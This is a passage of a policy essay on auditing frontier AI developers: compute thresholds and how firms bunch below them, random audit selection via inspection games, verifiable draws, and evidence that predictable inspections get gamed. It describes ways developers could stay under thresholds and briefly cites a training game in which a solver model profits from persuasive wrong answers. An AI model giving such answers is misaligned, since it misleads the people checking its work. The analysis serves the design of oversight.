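The best evidence on how companies respond to a published threshold comes from tax. Spain's tax agency has a Large Taxpayers Unit, which monitors firms that report more than €6 million in annual revenue and has more auditors per firm than the ordinary tax offices. Tax rates don't change at €6 million, so a firm that stays below that threshold mainly avoids closer attention.

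In *Under the Radar* (2018), Miguel Almunia and David Lopez-Rodriguez studied the accounts of Spanish firms from 1999 to 2007. They counted the firms at each level of reported revenue and compared those counts with a smooth curve estimating how many there would be without the threshold. For example, if the curve predicts 100 firms in a narrow band just below €6 million and there are 130, the excess, which economists call bunching, is 30. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found clear bunching just below the threshold and fewer firms than expected just above it.

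A firm can stay below the threshold by selling less or by reporting less than it sells. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez concluded that underreporting was the main response. Bunching below the threshold was stronger in sectors where transactions leave more of a paper trail, such as those selling mostly to other businesses. Extra auditors can do more when they have records to compare, so firms in those sectors had more to fear from crossing the threshold. The researchers calculated that extending the stricter monitoring to smaller firms would substantially increase welfare.

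Bunching reveals only part of the evasion. A firm with €4 million in sales that reports €3 million is far from the threshold, so it doesn't add to the bunching. Publishing the threshold also let researchers detect the problem, and the tax agency could have responded by auditing more of the firms just below it, so the bunching doesn't prove that Spain should have kept the number secret.

AI developers might also try to stay below a threshold, though they would need different methods. A developer can use less compute, which usually makes the model worse, or count less of the compute it used. Suppose it trains a large model with 9 × 10^25 operations and uses that model's answers to train a smaller one with 3 × 10^25. The smaller model is far below California's threshold if only the second run counts, but above it, at 1.2 × 10^26, if both do. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*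 (2025) recommends counting all the compute a project spends upstream of the final system. It also suggests that policymakers may want to regulate developers or families of similar models, because two models may differ only by a little fine-tuning.

A developer can also make the model more capable without adding to the training total by spending more compute when it answers questions. Neither law's threshold counts that compute, so better accounting of the training run won't solve this problem.

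### What Anthropic's compute figures show

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had overestimated how much compute the company uses. He said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and that some took far less. IT之家 reported his remarks in a Chinese news article, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). According to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, the figure includes training after the initial run, which makes it roughly comparable to a figure calculated by California's method.

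Anthropic's case looks a bit like that of the Spanish firms. The company supported SB 53, which sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, and most of its models turn out to be under it. But detecting bunching requires a reasonable estimate of how much compute Anthropic would have used without the threshold, and nobody outside the company has one. Even a full list of its 2026 models would be too short to reveal a clear excess just below the threshold.

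The public facts don't fit avoidance very well. A developer avoiding the law would want to use as much compute as it could without crossing the line, but some Claude models were well below it. Compute is also expensive, which is reason enough to use less of it. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the line for large developers to 10^25. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers because the company thinks it trains more efficiently. The recommendation counts against avoidance but isn't conclusive, since companies sometimes support rules that burden their rivals too.

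The timing helps a little. In March 2025, about six months before SB 53 became law, Willison (2025) quoted a note in which the business professor Ethan Mollick said Anthropic had told him that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model, though future models would be much bigger. So the company was already below the threshold when California adopted it. But the number was not new, because a 2023 order by President Biden had used it for reporting requirements until Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

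Planning documents showing that a developer chose the size of a training run to stay under the threshold would be convincing evidence of avoidance. So would a cluster of models from several developers trained with around 9 × 10^25 operations. A jump in the size of training runs soon after a regulator raised the threshold would also be suspicious.

The figures are much stronger evidence that compute is a weak proxy for capability. California chose 10^26 operations to identify frontier models, but some models trained with less compute have advanced the frontier. McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that took 3 × 10^26 operations in the first year would take 10^26 in the second and about 3 × 10^25 in the third. By then an equally dangerous model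 would be far below California's threshold, even if nobody had tried to stay under it.

McCandlish also said that relying on the 10^26 line alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. If he is right, the line missed the kind of case a review is supposed to catch. A model can also use more compute without being much more capable. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI's Grok 4 had been pretrained on more data than any other model at the time, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

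A compute threshold may still be useful. McCandlish spoke of "most" Claude models, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in backslashN's thread, points out that the company's largest models could still be above 10^26. If so, the threshold still catches the largest models but misses many of the efficient ones.

Even with a published threshold, outsiders can't tell whether a model should have been reviewed unless the developer also publishes the model's training compute. Developers usually keep this figure secret for competitive reasons, and outside estimates can be far off. Nesov had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models initially took 3 × 10^26 operations, but lowered his estimates after Anthropic's statement. The EU partly addresses this problem by requiring the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which identifies the models without giving their compute.

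### Making a threshold harder to avoid

Lowering the threshold would cover more of the efficient models, but also more models that pose little risk. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for this reason. He said it could impose costs on smaller developers and give richer laboratories an advantage, and he put the leading models at about 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). In October he had warned that a draft bill with the 10^25 threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

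He has a point about "eventually", given how many models Kumar and Manning expect to pass 10^25. A revenue test like California's would protect most startups, but it would also exempt a small company with a very dangerous model. Judging by Anthropic's figures, such a model might not need an enormous training run.

#### Several triggers at once

An auditor could use several triggers, such as compute, scores on capability tests, number of users and serious incidents. It matters a lot whether a model has to meet any one of them or all of them. Suppose avoiding a review is worth $10 million to a developer, and it would cost $6 million to stay below the compute line and $8 million to stay below a capability line. If either line triggers a review, the developer has to stay below both. That could cost $14 million, so it accepts the review. If the auditor reviews only models above both lines, the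 developer can escape for $6 million. (The two costs may overlap, because a model trained with less compute usually scores lower as well.)

The federal threshold currently depends only on cyber capability. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, Rosen and O'Brien collect reactions from researchers at a policy institute who want the threshold to cover more. Theo Bearman would add chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, and the ability to speed up research autonomously. O'Brien wants the NSA to consider models that companies use only internally, which may be their most capable.

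Pretraining loss is another possible trigger. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and a lower loss generally means a stronger model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies use limits based partly on loss to pace their own development. Unlike compute, loss would reflect improvements in algorithms. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the later reinforcement-learning stage, so it would miss whatever a model gains there. An auditor could also combine its measures into a single risk score, as some tax agencies do.

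#### A power to designate other models

The European Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations. It can do so on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, using criteria listed in the Act, such as the model's capabilities and how many people use it. This power gives developers less reason to stop just below the line. In the example above, staying below the line saves the developer $10 million and costs $6 million, a net saving of $4 million. If there is a 50% chance that the Commission designates the model anyway, the expected saving falls to $5 million, which is less than the cost.

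The power to designate a model works only if the regulator finds out about the model, which is difficult when a developer uses it internally and hasn't announced it. The power also lets officials punish a company they dislike or spare one they favor. Publishing the criteria and the reasons for each designation would reduce that danger without telling developers how to avoid being designated. California has no equivalent power under SB 53. From 2027 a state agency will review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes, but legislators will have to act on them.

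#### A public floor and a confidential second test

The most promising design combines the two kinds of threshold. The Tech Policy Press commentary proposes a public screen based on compute or capability and updated over time, followed by classified benchmarks. Every developer could then tell whether the government wanted to see its model, and the test items would stay secret.

The floor can be low if the second test is short. Suppose 30 models a year exceed a public floor, the second test takes two days for each, and five go on to a 30-day review. The auditor spends 60 days on the tests and 150 on the reviews, a total of 210, compared with 900 if it reviewed all 30. This also addresses much of Sacks's objection, because most small developers above the floor would face two days of testing instead of a month. They would still have to give testers secure access to an unreleased model.

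Anthropic's figures are a reason to set such a compute floor nearer 10^25 than 10^26, and to keep the power to designate models below it for review. The auditor should also publish its rules for counting compute, so that developers can't use their own accounting to stay under the floor.

Someone other than the NSA needs to check the confidential stage. The Federation of American Scientists recommends federally funded research centers, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, because they already do classified work and don't depend on developers for money. The centers would assess the models, but cleared federal agencies would make the final decision.

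The case for secrecy is strongest for the second threshold, at least while the auditor is using it. An auditor could tell a developer that its model qualified because of its ability to break into networks, without giving the score or the pass mark. A developer with several models would still narrow down the threshold over time, so the auditor would have to replace the tasks regularly. Keeping the public floor secret as well would do little to slow this and would leave newcomers unsure whether to come forward.

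## Choosing models at random and publishing the odds

A threshold determines which models an auditor could examine, but more models may qualify than its staff can examine. If the auditor always picks the same few, the developers of the rest have little to worry about. Choosing by lottery gives every qualifying model a chance of being examined. The auditor then has to decide whether to publish the audit rate (the chance that it will examine a given model in a given period) and whether to publish the draw (the list of models it picked).

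Game theorists have studied this kind of problem since the 1960s, when they were working out how to check compliance with arms control treaties. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys that research and its later uses in accounting, insurance and environmental monitoring. The research suggests that an inspector should publish how often it inspects but keep each random selection secret, as long as something binds it to the published rate.

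### The inspection game

An inspection game has an inspector that can't check everything and another party that will break a rule if it expects to get away with it. For an AI developer, the rule might be to finish certain safety work before releasing a model, and the violation would be to skip that work. Four numbers describe the developer's position:

- g is what the developer gains from a violation that nobody catches, here 4.
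- L is what it loses if the auditor catches it, here 16.
- d is the detection probability, the chance that an audit finds a violation that is there, here 0.5.
- p is the audit rate.

The auditor catches a violation with probability pd, so a developer that violates can expect to gain

(1 − pd) × g − pd × L

A developer that complies gains nothing. Violating therefore stops paying when this expression falls to zero, which happens at

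p = g / (d(g + L))

With these numbers, p is 4 / (0.5 × 20), or 0.4. If ten developers have one model each, the auditor has to examine four of them. At a rate of 30%, a developer would still gain 1 on average by violating, and at 50% it would lose 1 on average.

The auditor has its own interests. Say that an audit costs it 1 and a violation that it fails to prevent costs it 10, in units that needn't match the developer's. An audit that finds a violation prevents the harm. There are four possible outcomes for each model:

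| | Developer complies | Developer violates |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor examines the model | Auditor loses 1, developer gains 0 | Auditor loses 6, developer loses 6 |
| Auditor leaves it alone | Auditor loses 0, developer gains 0 | Auditor loses 10, developer gains 4 |

The auditor's loss of 6 is the cost of the audit plus the expected loss from a 50% chance of missing the violation. The developer's loss of 6 is the average of gaining 4 and losing 16.

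None of these outcomes is stable. If developers comply, the auditor can save money by not examining anything. Developers will then start violating, which makes audits worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone), both sides randomize. The auditor examines 40% of models, because at any other rate developers would either all comply or all violate. Developers violate at the rate q that leaves the auditor indifferent between auditing and not. The auditor's expected loss per model is 1 + 5q if it audits and 10q if it doesn't. These are equal when q is 20%, and the loss is then 2 either way.

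### What a binding announcement adds

Now suppose the auditor announces the 40% rate in advance and has to stick to it. Developers can no longer gain by violating, so they comply. Audits still add an average of 0.4 per model to the auditor's loss, but there are no violations. Over ten models, its expected loss falls from 20 to 4.

The auditor does the same number of audits in both cases. von Stengel (2016) proves in *Recursive Inspection Games* that, in all games with this structure, the inspector chooses the same rate and the other party gets the same expected payoff with or without a binding commitment, but the other party is certain to comply only under commitment. At exactly 40%, a developer does equally well by violating or complying, so the auditor should commit to a slightly higher rate. A rate of 41% would cost the auditor 0.41 per model.

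The mathematician Michael Maschler had the basic idea in 1966. It is now called inspector leadership, because the inspector moves first by fixing its odds and the other party responds to them. In the version von Stengel describes, the inspector decides whether to inspect in each period by using a roulette wheel or another device with a verifiable probability. Everyone knows the odds, but the other party has to act before it learns the result.

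The commitment matters because the auditor would be tempted to break its word. Once every developer complies, each audit lowers the auditor's payoff by 1 and finds nothing, so the auditor would skip the audits if it could do so quietly, and developers can work this out. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) makes the same point with a small game in which the leader gets 1 without commitment and 2 if it binds itself to a particular action. If the leader only says it will take that action, it still gets 1, because the other player knows the leader would do better to break its word.

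### Keeping the draw secret

If the draw leaks before developers act, the auditor does worse than if it had never committed. The developers of the four chosen models comply because an audit is certain, and the other six violate freely. The auditor loses 4 from audits and 60 from violations, a total of 64, compared with 20 without commitment.

Conitzer's game shows the same effect more generally. The leader can get an expected payoff of almost 2.5 by committing to choose randomly between its two actions with nearly even odds, but only if the other player moves without knowing the result. If the other player sees the result first, the leader can expect at most 2, which it could also get without randomizing.

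The draw only has to stay secret until the developer can no longer change what the audit will examine. If the audit is about safety work that should have happened before release, the auditor can name the models on the day of release. If it is about how a company monitors its internal systems, where staff could fix problems in an afternoon, even a day's notice might be too much. But developers need time to arrange secure access and find documents. An auditor can get most of the benefit of notice by asking all ten developers to prepare before it names the four.

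The audits themselves can also reveal the result of a draw. If the auditor has said it will examine exactly four models this quarter, and everyone hears about four audits in the first month, the other six developers know they are safe for the next two months. In von Stengel's main model, the inspector has a fixed number of inspections to use over a longer series of periods, and the other party can count them as they happen. Under inspector leadership, the other party complies while any inspections remain, then violates in every period left, up to the number of violations it wants to commit.

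For example, suppose an auditor can audit a developer once over two quarters, an audit always detects a violation if there is one, and the penalty is four times the gain from violating. By von Stengel's formula, the auditor should audit in the first quarter with probability 1/6. The developer complies in the first quarter, then safely violates in the second if the audit has already been used, which happens one time in six.

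Suppose the auditor instead draws afresh each quarter, with a slightly more than 20% chance of an audit. The developer can then infer nothing about next quarter from having just been audited, and it never gains by violating. The auditor does about 0.4 audits on average, compared with 1 under the fixed budget, but about 4% of the time it will need to do two.

The same applies to ten models. If the auditor makes a separate 40% draw for each model, a developer learns nothing about its own chances from news of other audits. But the number of audits varies, and in about 5% of quarters the auditor will have to examine seven or more, so it needs spare staff or an arrangement to borrow them. A draw of exactly four is easier to plan for, but the auditor should then start all four audits at about the same time.

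### When there are too few audits to deter everyone

An auditor that can afford only two audits could spread them over all ten models. Each developer then faces a 20% chance of an audit, at which violating is still worth 2, so all ten violate. The auditor would do better to choose five of the models at random, name them publicly, and announce that it will examine two of those five without saying which. Those five developers face a 40% chance and comply. The other five know that nobody will check and violate. Violations fall from ten to five, and the auditor's expected loss falls from 92 to 52. (The 40% leaves no margin, so in practice it might be safer to name four models and audit them at 50%.)

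Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, developed this idea for policing. In their example, the police can check 50 of 100 people. Half of the 100 would never commit a crime, and the other half would unless they were certain to be caught. If the police check people at random, 50 people commit crimes. Now suppose that half of each group has brown eyes and the rest have blue eyes. If the police announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes, only the 25 blue-eyed people who are willing to commit crimes do so. The choice of eye color is arbitrary, and the method works because people know their own eye color.

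They prove that the police never need more than two groups. When the budget grows, the police should usually enlarge the group under closer scrutiny instead of checking it more often. With a third audit, the AI auditor could name seven of the ten models, and with a fourth it could cover all ten.

A crackdown doesn't always help. In the example all developers have the same g and L, so an audit rate has no effect until it reaches 40% and then deters everybody. But real developers will differ. Suppose a 20% rate deters half of them and a 40% rate deters only 60%, because the rest are much more tempted. Auditing everyone at 20% then leaves 50% violating, while auditing half of them at 40% and the rest not at all leaves 70%. Eeckhout and colleagues show that an even spread is best whenever each increase in the rate deters fewer people than the one before.

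#### Evidence from Belgian roads

Eeckhout and colleagues tested the theory on speeding in the Belgian province of East Flanders from 2000 to 2003. The police announced some of their radar checks through newspapers, radio and the internet. Each announcement gave a section of highway and a six-hour period, but not the direction of traffic or the exact place. The police also hid the radar. They set the schedule at least a month ahead and rotated the checks across roads and times, so the schedule was close to random.

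An announcement raised a driver's chance of passing a working radar from about 1–2% to about 20–24%. Speeding fell by 5–15.5% on one major highway, 8–18.7% on the other and 1.9–8.6% on a minor one, depending on the statistical model. These are relative changes, so in one estimate for the second major highway, the share of vehicles speeding fell from 5.0% to about 4.5%. On the minor highway, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance once the researchers allowed for traffic and time of day.

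The police also behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Between 2000 and 2002, their budget for tickets more than doubled. They used it to increase the number of announced checks from 66 to 337, while the chance of meeting a radar during an announced check stayed at about one in four.

The study is good evidence that people respond to published odds when the draw stays hidden. It is weaker evidence that crackdowns work better than spreading enforcement evenly, because the police recorded speeds only when a radar was running and never tried an even spread. The response was also fairly small for such a large increase in the odds. Some drivers probably missed the announcements, but an AI developer would probably notice its own name on a list of five.

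#### Crackdowns on AI developers

The theory assumes that people can't switch groups. Belgian drivers had little reason to switch, because the alternative was usually a slow country road, but an AI developer might be able to delay a release by a few weeks until the model came off the list. The auditor could prevent this by keeping each chosen model on the list until its release.

A more serious objection is that under a crackdown, half the developers know they can violate safely. That may be acceptable for speeding, where the aim is to reduce the total, but it is much harder to accept if a single violation could be catastrophic. If the auditor knows that some models are more dangerous than others, it should keep those in the crackdown group permanently, which requires a risk score. It could also make its audits more thorough. Raising the detection probability from 0.5 to 1 would halve the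 required audit rate, to 20%, so two audits would be enough to cover all ten models. Perfect detection isn't realistic, but a few thorough audits can deter as much as many superficial ones.

### Errors about the developer's incentives

The auditor needs to know g, L and d to choose its rate, and the developer has every reason to hide the first two. The rate is quite sensitive to all three:

| Gain g | Loss L | Detection probability d | Audit rate needed |
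|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 6 | 16 | 0.5 | 55% |
| 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 4 | 16 | 0.25 | 80% |
| 4 | 16 | 0.9 | 22% |

If L is below 4 in this example, even auditing every model won't deter violations. This is a real possibility for AI audits in the United States, where penalties are still weak. Random selection lets an auditor spread a credible threat over more models only if penalties are already large enough to deter violations.

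Setting the rate too low is far worse than setting it too high. Suppose the auditor commits to 40% because it thinks g is 4, but g is really 6. All ten developers violate, and the auditor's expected loss is 84. If it instead commits to 55% and g is really 4, its expected loss is 5.5 rather than 4. An auditor unsure of g should therefore choose a rate well above the one it thinks necessary. In reality, developers have different incentives, so a rate slightly too low would lead only some of them to violate, but the asymmetry would remain as long as violations do much more harm than audits cost.

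The case for keeping a rate secret is also strongest when the rate is too low. If an auditor that can manage only 20% published that rate, every developer would learn that violating is worth the risk. If it said nothing, some might guess that the rate was 40% and comply. Eeckhout and colleagues cite the criminologist Lawrence Sherman, who gave police similar advice. He recommended publicizing crackdowns heavily and then scaling them back in secret, though he warned that the bluff could stop working if police overused it. With only ten models and two audits a quarter, developers would probably work out the real rate within a year by counting audits and comparing notes. A crackdown uses the same two audits without relying on developers to misjudge the rate.

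### When developers can't see the true rate

Developers may judge even an honest auditor by what they have seen rather than by its published rate. Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, study a leader whose followers see only a limited number of its past actions. They find that committing to the exact threshold is very fragile. In one example, the leader's payoff is 1/2 if followers know its strategy perfectly, but 0 if they have to estimate it from any finite number of observations.

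The same thing happens in the audit example. Suppose that a developer watches a number of past decisions about whether to audit a model, and violates if the auditor chose to audit in fewer than 40% of them:

| True audit rate | Chance that the developer violates after 10 decisions | After 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 38% | 46% |
| 50% | 17% | 2% |
| 60% | 5% | Under 0.1% |

Watching more decisions helps a lot at a true rate of 50%, but not at 40%, because there the estimate is still about as likely to fall just below the threshold as above it. Muthukumar and Sahai recommend committing to a strategy slightly inside the safe region, with a margin that can shrink as observations accumulate. An auditor of frontier models should probably start with a large margin, because there are so few models that developers might take years to see 100 decisions.

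A follower's uncertainty sometimes helps the leader. In a zero-sum game, where one side's loss is the other's gain, any mistake by the follower benefits the leader. In another of Muthukumar and Sahai's examples, the leader's expected payoff rises from 1/2 to 3/4 when the follower has seen only one past action. The inspection game, however, isn't zero-sum, because a violation that the auditor catches hurts both sides. Muthukumar and Sahai also prove that, in general, the most a leader can gain from followers' misperceptions shrinks as followers see more of the leader's behavior, which is another reason not to rely on a bluff.

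Security agencies have a related worry, because they often don't know whether attackers are watching them. Los Angeles International Airport has used game theory to randomize its police checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US Federal Air Marshals Service has used it to assign marshals to flights. Both systems assume that an attacker studies the odds before choosing a target. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) examines what the defender should do if the attacker might not have studied the odds. It shows that in many such games, including the airport's, the best strategy for a defender under observation is also an equilibrium strategy when nobody is watching, so the defender can use it in either case. This holds if a patrol that can cover a set of targets could also cover any part of that set.

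This resembles von Stengel's result that the audit rate is 40% with or without commitment. Apart from the safety margin, an auditor that isn't sure whether developers believe its announcement can use the same rate either way. However, Korzhyk and colleagues find that their result often fails when an attacker can hit several targets at once, much as a developer with several models in scope could commit violations on all of them. In their model, the attacker also always attacks something, so the defender only influences where, while an AI developer can choose to comply.

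### Auditors that nothing binds

Without commitment, raising the penalty reduces audits but not violations. Suppose the government increases L from 16 to 36. The audit rate that makes developers indifferent falls to 4 / (0.5 × 40), or 20%, so the auditor halves its audits. The violation rate stays at 20%, because it depends only on the auditor's costs and on how likely an audit is to find a violation. The auditor's expected loss also stays at 2 per model.

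If the auditor is committed to its published rate, the same increase in penalties lets it announce 20% instead of 40% with still no violations, and its expected loss falls from 0.4 to 0.2 per model. So a government that plans to raise penalties should first make sure auditors have to follow their published rates.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin et al., 2026) finds the same paradox in a game between two AI models during training. One model, the solver, answers questions and gets some benefit from giving a persuasive wrong answer. The other, the auditor, decides whether to send the answer for a more expensive check. In equilibrium, the rate of checking equals this benefit divided by the gap between the solver's reward for a good answer and its penalty for a bad one. Doubling the gap therefore halves the rate of checking. The share of good answers depends only on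 the auditor's rewards and costs, so a larger penalty for the solver doesn't change it.

This equilibrium is generally unstable in training, so Agarwal and colleagues added a program that keeps adjusting both models' rewards. It reduced a small language model's hallucinations on programming tests by as much as 52%. Their models learn gradually from rewards instead of planning ahead as a company would, so the experiment is weak evidence of how developers would respond to a regulator. But it is a reminder that the auditor's incentives matter as much as the penalty.

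The paradox also assumes that the auditor cuts back as soon as an extra audit isn't worth its cost. Real auditors may be slower to do so. An auditor that has already hired its staff for the year saves little by leaving them idle, so an extra audit might cost it 0.1 instead of 1. In the example, that would reduce the violation rate from 20% to 2%. Paying for the year's audits in advance is therefore a fairly good substitute for a binding promise.

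A contract with an overseer could also bind the auditor to its published odds, if the overseer counts the audits and penalizes a shortfall. But an auditor can't commit to a 40% chance of examining a model that the developer may not hand over. Random selection is easier to arrange inside one company. If its contract guaranteed access to all training runs and internal systems, an embedded team could agree on a rate at the start and then pick at random which ones to examine each week.

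Commitment benefits the auditor, but what benefits the auditor doesn't always benefit the public. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models audits of machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of someone's data from a trained model after they ask for its deletion. More thorough removal makes the model worse, so the company is tempted to do less. The auditor decides how many tests to run, and each one has some chance of detecting the remaining influence. The paper compares an auditor that announces the number of tests in advance with one that keeps it secret.

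They prove that the auditor is always better off announcing its audit rate. But if it cares enough about its revenue from fines, after subtracting its costs, it announces a lower rate than it would have chosen in secret, and the company removes the data less thoroughly. The auditor then saves money on tests and collects more in fines. The researchers tested this with a handwriting classifier trained on 1,000 images, which is much smaller than a frontier system, but the conflict of interest doesn't depend on the size of the system. An auditor that keeps the fines shouldn't set its own audit rate. The Belgian police in Eeckhout and colleagues' study, by contrast, didn't keep the money from speeding tickets.

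The model also suggests that raising fines has diminishing returns, because each further improvement in removal damages the company's AI model more than the last. In the simple inspection game, the developer only chooses whether to violate. When developers can also comply partially, higher penalties may improve behavior even without commitment.

### Proving that the draw was fair

If the auditor draws models in secret, it could leave out a friendly developer's models and claim that they weren't drawn. Outsiders can check that it examined four of ten models, but not that it chose the four at random. A cryptographic hash function offers an easy solution. It turns any piece of data into a short string of characters. The same data always gives the same string, but nobody can feasibly work backward from the string to the data or find other data that gives the same string.

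The procedure might go like this:

1. The auditor publishes a numbered list of the models in scope and the exact rule for turning a random seed into a draw.
2. It generates a long random number, the seed, and keeps it secret. It publishes the hash of the seed.
3. It makes the draw. For example, it could hash the seed together with each model's number, treat each result as a fraction between 0 and 1, and examine every model whose fraction is below 0.4.
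4. When the audits are over, it publishes the seed. Anyone can hash it, compare the result with the hash from step 2, and then repeat step 3 to see whether the auditor examined the right models.

The hash doesn't reveal the seed beforehand, and it prevents the auditor from switching to another seed afterward. The seed has to be long, because a developer could hash all million possible six-digit seeds in a few seconds, find the one that matched and work out the draw. The auditor also needs a new seed for every round.

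This version still has a loophole, because the auditor can try out seeds before it publishes the hash. Suppose it wants to protect three of the ten models and the rule picks exactly four. One seed in six leaves out all three, so the auditor would need only about six tries. To prevent this, it can publish the hash on Monday and promise to combine its seed with a future public random number, such as Saturday's national lottery numbers, which it can't know when it chooses the seed. Developers will know the lottery numbers on Saturday, but they still can't work out the draw without the seed.

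Some models in scope may be secret, particularly those a developer uses only internally. The developer could register such a model under a code number and give its identity to the auditor and an overseer. The public could then check the draw without learning what the model was, and the overseer could check that the auditor had examined the right one.

An auditor could still refuse to publish the seed after an awkward draw, so its contract should treat a missing seed as a failed round. It could also leak the seed to a favored developer, who would then know the draw. Splitting the seed between the auditor and the overseer until the day of the draw would leave less time for a leak. A fair draw doesn't prove that the audits took place or that anyone did them properly. The auditor would have to prove this by publishing a list of completed audits along with the seed, with enough detail about the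 work on each model to show that the detection probability was near what the auditor had assumed.

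## What inspected parties did when inspections could be predicted

Keeping the draw secret is worthwhile only if developers would behave differently once they knew it. No study seems to have tested this on AI developers, but there is good evidence from polluters, fish sellers, an accounting firm and hospitals. The hospitals did about equally well with and without notice. The others took advantage of what they knew, and how much they gained depended largely on what they could change before the inspector looked.

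### Air pollution on monitored days

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits particulate pollution in outdoor air. Counties that exceed the limits face stricter rules for their factories and can lose federal highway money. Many sites run their pollution monitors only every sixth day because running them daily costs about twice as much. The EPA publishes the monitoring dates for the whole year in advance.

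Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used a NASA satellite to compare pollution on monitored days with pollution on the other five days of each six-day cycle. The satellite passes over each site every morning and measures how much sunlight airborne particles block. At 1,193 sites between 2001 and 2013, pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so they can't easily explain the gap. It did not appear around sites that monitored every day, or around monitors for pollutants with no legal limit. When a monitor closed for good, the gap around it disappeared, even though the EPA's calendar continued.

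The gap was much larger in counties that risked exceeding the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic meter. It averaged 1.6% overall, but was over 7% when a county's pollution in the previous month had been above that limit and roughly zero when the air had been clean. Even the average gap could matter to a county close to the limit. If its air averages 15.2 on unmonitored days and is 1.6% cleaner when the monitor is running, the monitor will record about 14.96, and the county will pass.

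After a monitor closed, pollution rose on the days when it would have run and barely changed on other days. So people had been cutting pollution on monitored days without moving it to the days in between. As a result, the official record made the rest of the year look cleaner than it was.

Zou suspects that local governments helped to coordinate this, because they see last month's readings and factories usually don't. When they expect bad air, many local governments issue advisories asking residents to drive less and save energy. Zou examined 6,232 advisories and found that they were about 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day. That is only about 100 suspicious advisories, so they can't explain most of the gap. Large gaps were also more common in counties with a lot of wood-product manufacturing. Those plants run at about 60% of capacity, so they can easily move production by a day,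 which would be very expensive for a coal plant that runs around the clock.

A random schedule is the obvious solution, but somebody local would still need to know the dates because staff have to collect the filters by hand. More frequent monitoring might work without any secrecy. At sites that monitored every third day, the gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days was below 0.3%, and Zou couldn't distinguish it from zero.

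### Fish sellers and the inspectors' timetable

More frequent inspections didn't clearly help in Chile, where fish vendors could hide the evidence. Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduce. Most vendors sell at street markets, and groups of them, called circuits, rotate between several markets, usually returning to each on the same weekdays.

*Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports a randomized trial run with the national fisheries service during the 2015 ban. Inspectors visited 83 of the 106 circuits and could confiscate illegal hake and fine the vendor $200, about two weeks' earnings. In 39 circuits they kept a fixed schedule, such as Mondays and Wednesdays at 9 a.m. In the other 44, the researchers varied the day from week to week without changing the number of visits. The trial also varied whether inspectors came once or twice a week.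 Mystery shoppers then visited stalls about 900 times and tried to buy hake, including any not on display.

| Inspections | Change in the share of stalls selling hake | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | −6.0 points | No |
| Unpredictable | −19.2 points | Yes |
| Twice a week | −7.0 points | No |
| Once a week | −16.2 points | Borderline |

The changes are measured against markets that had neither inspections nor the publicity campaign the trial also tested. The difference between predictable and unpredictable visits is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.036), but the difference between one and two visits a week could easily be (p = 0.28).

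Vendors adapted by selling where and when inspectors didn't visit. The same vendor was more likely to offer hake at markets and on weekdays that inspectors hadn't visited than on those they had. This part of the evidence is weaker because the fisheries service didn't choose at random which markets to visit within each circuit.

Vendors also got better at passing inspections. Some kept the hake in a cooler behind the price board. Others put it on ice and claimed to have caught it in August, before the ban, which made inspectors much less likely to fine them. Many of these vendors admitted to the mystery shoppers that the "frozen" fish was fresh. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits were using one of these tricks. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak think this is why more visits may have backfired, since each one taught vendors a bit more about what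 inspectors overlooked. An air monitor doesn't have this problem because its readings don't depend on what anyone claims.

Predictable visits sometimes make sense. In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model, an inspector with very little capacity does better in the long run by concentrating on one market and giving up on the other, much like the police crackdowns in Belgium. Unpredictable visits also cost more each because inspectors have to be on call. Even so, J-PAL's *Protecting Fisheries through Enforcement and Information Campaigns in Chile* reports that infrequent, unpredictable visits were the most cost-effective strategy in the trial, and that the fisheries service has since made its enforcement less predictable.

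### The stolen inspection list at KPMG

The list of planned inspections can leak even when an inspector chooses its targets unpredictably. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects some of the audits that US accounting firms carry out. It keeps its selection criteria confidential and doesn't tell a firm which audits it has chosen until it is ready to. It found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 audits by KPMG, one of the largest firms, that it covered in its 2013 inspections.

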